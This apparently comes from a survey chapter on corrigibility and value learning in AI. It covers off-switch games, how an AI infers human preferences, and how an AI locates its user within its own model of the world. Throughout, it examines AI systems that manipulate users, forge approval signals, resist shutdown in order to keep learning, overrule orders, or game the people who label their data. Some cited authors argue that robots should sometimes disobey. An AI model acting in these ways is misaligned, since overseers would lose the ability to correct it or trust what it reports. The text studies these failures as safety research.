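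Obedience and vigilance also protect a human who changes their mind. A policy is non-obstructive for a given change in the human's utility and behavior if, after the change, the human is at least as well off on average as if the AI had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. If the AI would ever disobey, or leave the human unaware of a need to stop it, some possible utility function makes that single lapse arbitrarily harmful.

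The chatbot example shows why good results alone aren't enough. Suppose users come to care only about being obeyed, so that a conversation is worth 1 if it continues at their request, −1 if it continues against their request, and 0 if it ends.

| Chatbot's policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Original utility | Utility if users only want to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone and obey | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
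| Manipulate and obey | Yes | No | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | No | Yes | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the last policy, the chatbot manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. A user who wants to stop says "continue", and the chatbot shuts down. It therefore shuts down exactly when it should, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. But it also overrides every request, which hurts users if they care about having their requests followed.

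An AI that maximizes the human's utility, as in an assistance game, would rate the first and last policies equally on the original utilities. The counterfactual reward function also rates them equally, giving both 0.5. The last policy is also fragile. If the AI is wrong about manipulation and users' requests stay accurate, doing the opposite of what they ask gives them −0.5, while leaving them alone and obeying still gives 0.5. Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious AI that is uncertain enough about the human's values, and that doesn't shut down every time, can achieve shutdown alignment only by letting the human give the right instruction and then following it. This result doesn't apply to the manipulating chatbot because it can infer exactly what the user wants from the reversed request.

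Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that guarantees all three conditions whenever some policy can meet them. The AI maximizes any reward R the designers like, subject to three constraints:

- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- P(the human is vigilant) = 1
- E[U_(S=0)] ≥ 0.

The human's true utility, U, appears in the definition of vigilance and in the last constraint. Designers who knew U could build an AI to maximize it, and would have much less need for a stop request. They want the request mainly as a protection against getting U wrong, but the same mistake would also weaken that protection. If the designers of the chatbot wrongly assumed that everyone values the conversation, the "manipulate and obey" policy would pass all three tests, because under that assumption no user would need to ask the chatbot to stop.

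Developers could instead approximate the conditions without knowing U. To help with vigilance, an AI could explain the consequences of its plans, other AIs could debate them, and developers could use interpretability tools to look for lies. For caution, developers could penalize actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

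Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the AI had already passed its work to other systems. Ideally, the AI would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to its user.

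## Reading values from choices when the model of the human is wrong

Assistance games and direct learners both let an AI infer what a person wants from what the person does. To do this, the AI has to assume a decision rule for the person. If that rule is wrong, the AI will draw wrong conclusions even if every arrow in the diagram is correct.

### The usual rule

The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, the rule that Fisac and colleagues used to model teaching. When someone can let an act worth U go ahead or stop it for a value of 0, the rule becomes

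P(go | U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

As before, a larger β means a more reliable person. (Some papers divide by β instead of multiplying, so 0 means perfectly rational.) Mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. Someone with a 10% chance of wrongly approving an act worth −5 would have only about a 1.2% chance of wrongly stopping an act worth 10.

The AI cannot check this rule from inside its model, because it never observes U. A direct learner has the same problem with its assumption about how reliable its user is. The formula also contains β and U only as a product, so a person who stops some kind of act 90% of the time may be a careful judge of a small harm (β = 0.44 and U = −5) or a careless judge of a harm ten times as large (β = 0.044 and U = −50). The AI cannot tell which from more choices of the same kind. If it asks the person to rate the result afterwards, the rating is just another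 choice it has to interpret.

### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

In the earlier off-switch example, an act is worth 10 or −5 with equal probability, and the AI does best to wait for a rational human. Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the stakes. Waiting and obeying is worth

0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 4.25,

compared with 2.5 for acting at once. If the human says "stop", the probability that the act is good falls to 10%. The act is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so the AI stops.

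If the AI believes the human errs 40% of the time, waiting and obeying is worth only 2, so it prefers to act at once. Even after a "stop", it thinks the act has a 40% chance of being good and is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so it acts anyway. The AI has the same goal in both cases, but it stops obeying once it believes the error rate is above one third.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI should sometimes overrule people. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In their model, a robot that is certain of an act's value has no reason to defer to anyone less than perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out the opposite danger, that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so much that it is too inefficient to be useful.

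Whether the AI is right to overrule the human depends on how often the human really errs:

| Error rate the AI believes in | What the AI does | Average value if the human errs 10% of the time | Average value if the human errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Obeys | 4.25 | 2 |
| 40% | Acts whatever the human says | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | Does the opposite | −1.75 | 0.5 |

With these payoffs, trusting an unreliable human costs 0.5, while distrusting a reliable one costs 1.75.

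The last row comes from a comment on the post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. Human mistakes do little harm if the AI knows exactly how the person errs, but they do damage when the AI's model of them is wrong. A person who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is wrong 10% of the time, and an AI that knew the error rate was 90% could get 4.25 by reversing every answer.

According to the post, people will probably make more mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans. The AI could ask about one small step at a time, but answering would take the person a lot of time. The commenter also doubted that small steps are always easier to judge, since nobody could foresee the consequences of individual bits that an AI sends over the internet.

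An AI's incentive to defer to a human also depends on what each of them can observe. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer. The paper also shows that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can backfire by making the AI defer less often.

### Crediting the human with the AI's own signal

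Suppose next that the AI can produce the "go" signal itself, for example by pressing the approval button. If its likelihood, the assumed probability of the signal for each value of the act, still describes only a human who errs 10% of the time, it calculates

P(good | go) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The AI now estimates the act's value at 8.5, although nobody has judged the act and its average value is still 2.5. If the AI scores plans by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, as the sandwich drone did, it will rank forging the signal (8.5) above waiting for the human's answer (4.25).

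The AI does not make this update when its likelihood includes its own action. If the AI pressed the button, "go" was certain whether the act was good or bad, so the probability that the act is good stays at 0.5.

The same correction works for partial influence. Suppose the AI's persuasion produces a "go" half the time regardless of the act, and otherwise the human judges as usual. A good act then gets a "go" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and a bad one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. After a "go", the AI should assign a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or about 0.63, to the act being good. In the diagram, this correction requires an arrow from the AI's action to the signal or the human's choice. The AI also has to know how strong its influence is. If it underestimates that influence, it will still treat some of it as evidence that the act is good.

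### Orders from an imperfect supervisor

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders, estimates the human's values from them, and does what is best by that estimate. They prove that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best action. It can eventually gain more by disobeying a less rational human, but it learns that human's values more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of them.

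These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct, so Milli and colleagues also tested wrong models. The effect of a wrong β depends on how the robot estimates values. A robot that picks the values that make the orders most likely behaves the same way under any β, because a wrong β rescales its value estimates without changing their ranking. The optimal robot's behavior can change because it also uses its initial beliefs, and β determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to those beliefs.

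Leaving out a feature the human cares about is more harmful than including an irrelevant one. Suppose a robot car assumes that its passenger cares only about speed and wants to go either as fast or as slowly as possible. Neither preference makes a medium speed the best choice, so the robot will never obey an order to drive at one. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but still learned to make the best choices.

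Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it then checks whether it would have chosen the same action using the values it inferred from that order alone. If the actions often differ, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

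### When the fault is in the AI's own code

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this test would miss. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It watches the human choose the good action every time, and its predictions are always right, but when it acts for itself, it performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown commands.

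In Carey's main example, a robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, a programming mistake. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. The error makes the −50 look like 54, so a faulty robot always takes the risky action, which its reward function values at either 2 or 54. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

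Letting the human recommend a shutdown doesn't help. The faulty robot treats the recommendation as evidence about the human's preferences, but it rates continuing above shutting down under either preference.

A robot hard-coded to obey the command does better. The human orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey also tried a simple version of utility indifference, under which the robot accepted the command if avoiding it led to a slight loss and avoided it if doing so led to a slight gain.

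Milli and colleagues seem to answer Carey's worry with a theorem that a robot with correct beliefs about the human's preferences never lowers the expected reward by deviating from orders. Such a robot would therefore be right to overrule a mistaken command. Carey replies that people need a shutdown command for when the robot's beliefs are wrong, and recommends a small shutdown module whose code is simple enough to verify. The module should work even if the rest of the system has large errors, and the robot should have a slight incentive to keep it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise separates deference from the task reward, and ranks the parts of the AI's utility by strict priority.

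### Fully updated deference

An AI that is unsure of its goal may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose people try to shut the AI down, and it concludes that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Two other goals remain, equally likely, and achieving the right one is worth 1. If the AI picks one at random, it expects a value of 0.5. If it shuts down, it expects people to pursue the right goal themselves and achieve a value of 0.7, so it prefers shutdown to guessing. But it could stay on, learn which goal is right by watching people, and then achieve it for a value of 1. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it learns which goal is right.

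Designers could try to make the AI believe that human behavior reveals nothing about the right goal. That would remove its reason to stay on and learn, but it would also remove its reason to defer to people, since it deferred only because it expected them to act on the right goal.

If one of the AI's candidate goals is the right one, people get 1 instead of 0.7 when it ignores them. The danger is that all the candidates are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color. When they try to shut it down, it asks them what the color is. Once it knows, it has nothing more to learn from them, and they cannot correct its belief that they want paperclips.

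The same post relays a debate between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the assistance-game papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organization raised the problem. Russell objects that the AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out every better one from the start. He adds that a slightly wrong goal may not matter much, because if it gives people 99.9% of what the right goal would, they are probably still far better off than without the AI.

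Yudkowsky thinks every learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from human values, even after the AI had collected all the evidence worth having. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to shut down, but it still wouldn't make the AI accept shutdown. If the designers had left out one line of code, the AI would not let them add it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected.

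Some refusals to shut down have a simpler cause. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an AI plays the off-switch game for 100 rounds. If the human rejects its first proposal by saying "stop", the AI stays on, because another proposal may be better. The post's fix is to add a third answer, "wait", so that "stop" means that no proposal is worth making. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a similar problem during training, when a partly learned goal can give an AI a reason to avoid further updates.

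### Separating values from mistakes

All the fixes so far assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the AI cannot also learn this from a person's behavior, even if it knows exactly what they would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The AI knows the person's policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

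p(R) = π.

Every reward function fits, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed behavior. For example, a person who always says "stop" to a certain act might be any of these:

| The person's values | How the person chooses | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the act | Picks what they like best | Avoid the act |
| Likes the act | Picks what they like least | Perform the act |
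| Doesn't care | Says "stop" out of habit | Either |

Scientists often resolve such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. The second row reverses both the values and the planner of the first, which takes only a few more symbols. The third row needs little more than a list of what the person does. A realistic account would probably be longer than either, because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

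The claim about realistic accounts rests on an argument rather than a proof, and the other results assume a reasonable programming language. Even so, if an AI makes no further assumptions, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the human's behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The AI therefore needs assumptions about values or rationality that observation cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one, and it rules out the second row. But it is too strong, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for a minimal set of them.

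### People who are still learning what they like

A person may choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models someone who repeatedly asks a robot for one of several options. The robot decides which option the person gets. The person sees how good it was, but the robot sees only the requests.

If the person already knew their preferences and made only random mistakes, the robot could give them whatever they asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail forever when the person is still learning what they prefer. Suppose someone's usual desk layout is satisfactory on 50% of days and a new one on 70%. They know the first figure but not the second. They try the new layout and drop it if its average falls below 50%. There is a 30% chance that the first day goes badly, which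 sends them back to the old layout. A robot that reads their later requests as a settled preference can then keep them on the worse layout permanently.

A robot that knows the person is learning can have them try every option from time to time. If the person most often asks for whatever has worked best so far, the pair eventually settles on the best option.

People who learn better on their own are not always easier for a robot to help. Suppose each result is either good or bad, and a person asks the robot for the same option again after a good result and for a different one after a bad result. Alone, this person would keep returning to poor options. But the robot can infer from each request exactly how the last option turned out, so it can do as well as if it saw the results itself.

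In the standard diagram of an assistance game, an information link runs from the human's preferences, θ, to their choice. For a learner, the modeler should remove that link and draw the path

θ → result of the last option → next request.

The robot's choice also needs an arrow to the result, because it determines what the person gets to learn about.

### Means mistaken for ends

Even people who know what they want often choose something as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health.

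The paper shows that a small confusion between the two can have the worst possible result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day of unpleasant preparation is worth −1 and leads to a day worth 20. The next chance to prepare comes after an average of 98 ordinary days, worth 0 each. The best plan averages (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per day. Suppose the AI has learned that preparation is worth 1, because people so often choose it. By the learned values, that plan averages only 0.21 per day, while preparing every day averages 1. The AI therefore keeps the person preparing forever, at a true value of −1 per day.

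A common way of training reward models can cause this confusion. People compare short clips of behavior, and the method assumes they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward includes their expectations. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips show single steps and people judge this way, the learned reward ranks states entirely by what they are expected to lead to.

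Their proof that slight confusion leads to disaster covers only a small example like this one. They expect the same problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

### Preferences the AI can change

Most of these models assume that the person has one fixed θ. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when that assumption is false. In its example, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A model with a fixed θ has to treat one of the requests as a mistake, or find a single set of preferences that explains both. It cannot represent the possibility that Alice meant what she said each time.

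Carroll and colleagues replace θ with a series θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, which the AI's actions can affect. Each θ stands for everything that shapes the person's judgments at that time, including beliefs and moods. The designers then have to decide which θ to use when evaluating each action.

The paper compares eight possible answers using several examples. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once the theories have changed him, he rates each further exposure at 100. In another, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate living as one.

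| Who judges each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at that moment | The AI converts Bob, because later ratings outweigh the first |
| The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person at the start | The AI makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI still makes Derek a poet, and cannot help people improve their preferences |

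Several designs covered earlier resemble these answers. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second row, current-reward-function optimization to the third, and path-specific objectives to the fourth.

Making the AI plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. If Bob as he is at each step judges that step, converting him benefits the AI only from the third step on, so an AI that planned two steps ahead would have no incentive to do it. But a short-sighted AI may show people clickbait, which they rate well at first but which loses their trust later.

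Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which the AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person the AI could produce would rate that policy at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule permits influence that all the versions welcome. In Bob's case the versions disagree, so the only policy the rule permits is doing nothing.

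## Locating the human in a learned world model

A causal influence diagram has a node for the human because a modeler drew one. A capable AI learns its own model of the world, in which the human is an unlabeled physical system like any other. If the AI is supposed to obey a person's choice or learn from it, some part of the learned model has to serve as the human's node. The designers have to find that part themselves or give the AI a way to find it.

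### Where the choice begins

Suppose the owner of a bank account orders a payment. The order starts in the owner's brain and passes through their hand, the keyboard and the account before it reaches the AI. The designers could put the human's decision node at any of these points.

| Where the node is | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Account | It counts orders from anyone who is logged in, and from programs that run on a timer |
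| Keyboard | It counts typing errors, and anything a thief types after stealing the password |
| Hand | It counts tremors and forced movements, and misses spoken orders |
| Brain | The AI can hardly observe it, and persuasion still reaches it |

Even rare thefts can matter a lot. Suppose thieves place 2% of the orders from an account and always ask to move all the money, which the owner does in only 1% of their own orders. The probability that the owner placed such an order is

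0.98 × 0.01 / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1) ≈ 0.33.

An AI whose human node is the account treats all these orders as the owner's choice, although two thirds of them come from thieves.

Moving the decision node from the keystrokes into the owner's brain fixes this. The keystrokes become a chance node with arrows from the owner's choice and the thief's, and the AI treats them as evidence about what the owner chose. But the AI then has to infer a choice it can't observe, and it could tamper with any link between the brain and the keystrokes. If the AI had talked the owner into the payment, a node in the brain would still record the payment as the owner's choice.

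"The brain" isn't a precise location either. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asks in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) whether a person's inputs and outputs are the light on their retinas and the contractions of their muscles, or the voltages of neurons at the edge of the brain, or perhaps only the cortex. Whether an inner monologue counts is also unclear. Designers who settle on a boundary still have to point the AI to it. If they attach sensors to a person's muscles, the AI may learn to refer to the sensors instead of the muscles.

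### The labeling hypothesis

The designers could try to point to a certain choice by the user by showing the AI many situations and labeling the ones in which the user made that choice. Demski explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II* why this can fail, with the example of an AI that learns to build bridges.

If the AI learns to recognize bridge-building from camera images, it can satisfy its classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. In Demski's improved design, the AI learns a model of the world without any goal, just by trying to predict well. It separately learns a classifier that detects bridge-building from the state of this model. A new trick with a video should then fail, because the model contains a screen and no bridge. If the AI's understanding of physics changes, it can relearn the classifier from the same examples.

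But a good model of the world also includes the people who label the examples. This makes another classifier possible, which says "yes" to exactly those situations that people recorded as training examples for this system and labeled as bridge-building. Here is how the two compare:

| Situation | People's label | "A bridge is being built" | "People labeled this as bridge-building" |
|---|---|---|---|
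| A real bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A video of a bridge | No | No | No |
| A fake that fools the labelers | Yes | No | Yes |
| An imaginary bridge in a world without labelers | Yes | Yes | No |

More negative examples only add rows like the second, where both classifiers are right. An example could count against the labeling hypothesis only if its label differed from the one people gave it, which is impossible. Labeling mistakes favor the labeling hypothesis. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, the intended classifier gets 990 right, while the labeling hypothesis gets all 1,000. A preference for simple hypotheses might still favor the intended classifier, but Demski regards the labeling hypothesis as simple too.

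An AI trained on examples of "the user chose this" could likewise learn the concept "this is recorded in the training data as the user's choice." It would then try to bring about situations that would be recorded that way, whoever had made the choice. A commenter on Demski's post imagined an AI creating stimuli that would hack people's brains into labeling them as good examples, even if nobody were left alive to see them.

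Demski suggests letting people judge the AI's hypotheses, for example by classifying made-up cases. This helps in the last row of the table, where nobody in the imaginary world labels anything, so the labeling hypothesis implies "no" but people answer "yes". However, such cases don't rule out the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever people would call a bridge after reading a description of it. That hypothesis fits every answer they give, including the mistaken ones.

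People also have to understand the cases, so the AI has to explain parts of its learned model in human terms. Demski calls this a Pandora's box of its own. Interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity, might help, but their record is mixed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether such tools help an AI agent predict how changes to a prompt will alter a language model's behavior. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that just read the transcript. However, predicting behavior is a different task from finding a concept such as "the user's choice" inside a model.

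In the comments, Demski suspected that "what a human would want you to do in a situation" might be a better target than a utility function. This resembles approval-directed agents. The AI would again have to explain its situation to the human, including what it was thinking.

### When the human's concepts match nothing in the AI's model

The labels in the bridge example at least refer to something real. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

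Wentworth's general point is that people value things in their own models of the world. Nobody sees trees, cars or other people's happiness directly. They are latent variables, which a person infers from what they see and hear. In the simplest case, a rational person chooses the action a with the highest

E_H[u(X) | do(a)],

where H is the person's model, X stands for the latent variables in it and u is their utility function. The AI's model has other variables, Y. To help the person, the AI needs a translation from Y to X, and the pointers problem is to say what makes a translation correct.

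A good translation probably exists for some concepts, such as trees. Trees recur in many places, and examining one helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize the pattern. There is probably no translation for ghosts.

Other concepts only partly match something in the AI's model. A householder in the 1840s might want to get rid of the "bad air" that they believe causes cholera. The AI's model contains smells and bacteria, but no smell that causes cholera. If "bad air" means the smell, the AI should perfume the house. If it means the cause of the disease, the AI should clean the water. The householder's past choices may fit both meanings, because draining a cesspit removes the smell and the bacteria together.

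The AI could use the householder's model, but then its predictions would be as wrong as the householder's. If it uses its own model, the inputs to the householder's utility function may be undefined. Designers can choose the AI's model but not the human's, so better engineering can't remove this dilemma.

Asking people to compare possible worlds doesn't avoid the problem either. They can look only at pictures or descriptions, and may not notice a genocide in one of the worlds. They would give low ratings to worlds with mass graves in the news, so the AI might infer that they prefer genocides to go unreported. If the AI asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict what the actions would do. A premodern person couldn't have done this for genetic engineering, because they had no concept of it.

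We can't always learn what people value by watching what they do. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so no choice reveals how much they care. Armstrong and Mindermann's result was about irrational people, but this problem remains even if the person is perfectly rational.

Wentworth simplifies the problem by assuming a clean boundary between the person and the world they model. Real people are embedded agents, meaning they are part of the world they reason about. A person's model therefore includes a rough idea of themselves and of what counts as their own choice. Like "bad air", that idea may not correspond exactly to anything in the AI's model.

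### Testing whether a variable is a decision

An AI could also look for the human's choice by examining behavior. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

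A small example needs only two variables. D is which of two buttons a person presses, and U is whether they get tea. The left button brings tea 90% of the time and the right one 10%, so the person always presses the left. A machine with its left button jammed down would produce the same records. Three experiments tell the cases apart:

1. Swap the wiring, so that the right button brings tea 90% of the time, and make sure the person knows. The person switches to the right button, but the jammed button stays where it is.
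2. Disconnect the buttons, so that tea arrives half the time whichever one the person presses.
3. With the buttons still disconnected, raise the chance of tea to 80%. The person has no reason to change what they press.

The last two experiments check that the person adapted because of what pressing a button does. Suppose the button were on a lever that moved whenever someone adjusted the tea machine. The lever would pass the first experiment, but it would also move in the third, so the test would not count its movement as a decision.

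Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each variable an extra node for its rule, D̃ for the person's and Ũ for the tea machine's. The first experiment shows an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Because the arrow disappears when D no longer affects U, the test classifies D as a decision. It classifies U as a utility because the person responds to changes in U even though U leads to nothing else. In a longer diagram, the experimenter would also have to cut U off from its own effects to check that the person wants the tea itself rather than something it leads to.

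All these interventions change a rule, and the person has to know about the change. The experimenter would learn nothing from forcing one cup of tea to arrive after the person has settled on a rule. The experimenter has to tell the person about each change or repeat it until they learn, and then watch enough presses to estimate their new rule. The proof that the test finds the correct diagram also requires that agents always respond optimally, that they break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can give every variable any deterministic rule. Real people don't always respond optimally.

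Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether its design process is included. If an agent must adapt when its actions have different effects, a thermostat alone isn't one, because it doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a trained RL policy usually adapts only if developers retrain it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead uses a criterion that doesn't depend on how a system came about, namely whether its internal states can be interpreted as the beliefs of an agent solving a partially observable decision problem. By that standard, even a machine without outputs can have "actions", which exist only in the interpretation.

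An AI could run Kenton's experiments inside its world model without changing anything in the real world. The results would be only as good as the model's predictions of how people adapt. The experiments would also leave three problems unsolved for an AI looking for its user.

The test cannot determine where to make the cut, because its result depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the test labels those variables as decisions. An AI that models keystrokes but not brains will therefore classify the keystrokes as decisions.

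The test also doesn't identify who is making the decision. A thief with a stolen password adapts to consequences as readily as the owner does, and so does an AI that has taken over the keyboard.

The test also fails in assistance games, where the human and the robot share a utility. It identifies agents by grouping decisions with the utilities they serve, so it counts the human and the robot as one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this by also considering what each agent remembers.

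Their analysis also shows that the usual path test can fail when an AI uses a learned model of a person. Everitt's group had suggested basing a recommender system's utility on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The graph then has no path from the recommendations through the user's changed opinions to the utility, so the design looks safe. But developers commonly fit such a model to data on past clicks. If people became easier to influence, those data would change, and so would the predicted clicks and the system's recommendations. The system would then adapt to how it influences people, even though no path in the graph shows this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if the rule for each non-decision variable is independent of the other rules.

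### Finding the person who could have prevented the AI

Kosoy's PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", identifies the human by their role in the AI's creation. The AI's hypotheses describe the whole universe from the outside, including the AI itself and the programs that the universe runs, among them people. The AI counts a program as running if the world would look different if the program's output were different.

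The AI then goes through these steps:

1. Work out which of the running programs are agents.
2. Among the agents, find the AI's precursors, which are those that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.
3. Discard hypotheses with suspicious precursors, such as aliens running a simulation, and decide which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. Infer the humans' utility functions and maximize a combination of them.

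The first and last steps need a measure of how well a utility function U explains an agent G. Kosoy uses

g(G | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as G, judged by U)

and subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program for U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person makes 20 yes-or-no choices. By the utility function "wants tea", only one random policy in 2¹⁵ does as well as the person, and the function takes 6 bits to write down, so it scores 15 − 6 = 9. The function "wants to make exactly these 20 choices" fits perfectly, since only one policy in 2²⁰ does as well. But it takes 20 bits to list the choices, so it scores 0.

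This measure assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. It rules out a person who always picks what they like least, because almost any random policy would do better by their own utility function.

The subtraction may not be enough when there are many choices. Suppose a 300-bit program could reproduce all 1,000 of a person's choices. The function "wants to act as this program does" would score 1,000 − 300 = 700. If "wants tea" had a g of 600 and took 6 bits to describe, it would score 594. The AI would conclude that the person's only goal was to behave exactly as they do, including their mistakes.

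Kosoy's later version, now called computational superimitation, identifies the user by a tight causal loop between the user and the AI. For example, the AI might start up in a room with one person, who can read everything on its screen while a camera lets the AI see much of what the person does. No other agent affects the AI and responds to it so directly at that time. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no such user or more than one.

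In both versions, the AI takes the utility function from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by persuading the tea drinker to want water. The AI can use more than the user's past actions, because a program also determines what they would have done in other situations. Kosoy hopes that the same mathematics will determine the boundary between the person and the world, and speculates that under it, part of a person's inner life might count as input and output.

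One drawback of using the past is that the AI has to reconstruct it from present evidence, which somebody could fake or destroy. Another is that, as with the tea drinker's original wish, the user's later changes of mind matter only if the earlier user already wanted the AI to respect them. Kosoy acknowledges a related problem, that once the AI is confident it has found the user and their utility function, it defers to them only as far as that function requires. If it has found the wrong person, the actual user can't correct it.

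The AI might also become convinced that it lives in a simulation, whose creator would then be one of its precursors. Kosoy's answer relies on a conjecture that two agents of the right kind, with similar initial beliefs and mostly the same evidence, end up with similar beliefs. If the user is an agent of that kind, the AI should not come to believe in a simulator unless the user would too. Kosoy calls the proposal informal and says it is unclear whether people are agents of this kind. According to a later update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the research program still has open problems.

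### Asking what the user would have answered

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which PreDCA inspired, avoids having to find the boundary of a person. The AI only has to find two computer files:

1. Before the AI proper starts, a simple program generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to the user's computer.
2. The user thinks for a day and sends back another file, the answer.
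3. The AI starts. Its goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else.

A replacement question could ask the user for a way to score the AI's possible actions. The imagined user has only one day to answer, but can write notes that become the next question. A chain of 1,000 such days would give them almost three years to think.

The random file acts as a marker because an accidental copy elsewhere in the universe is extremely unlikely. A file of 1,000 random bits, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson describe how to locate the file mathematically. They consider pairs of programs. The first program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. They give more weight to simple,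 fast programs and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one.

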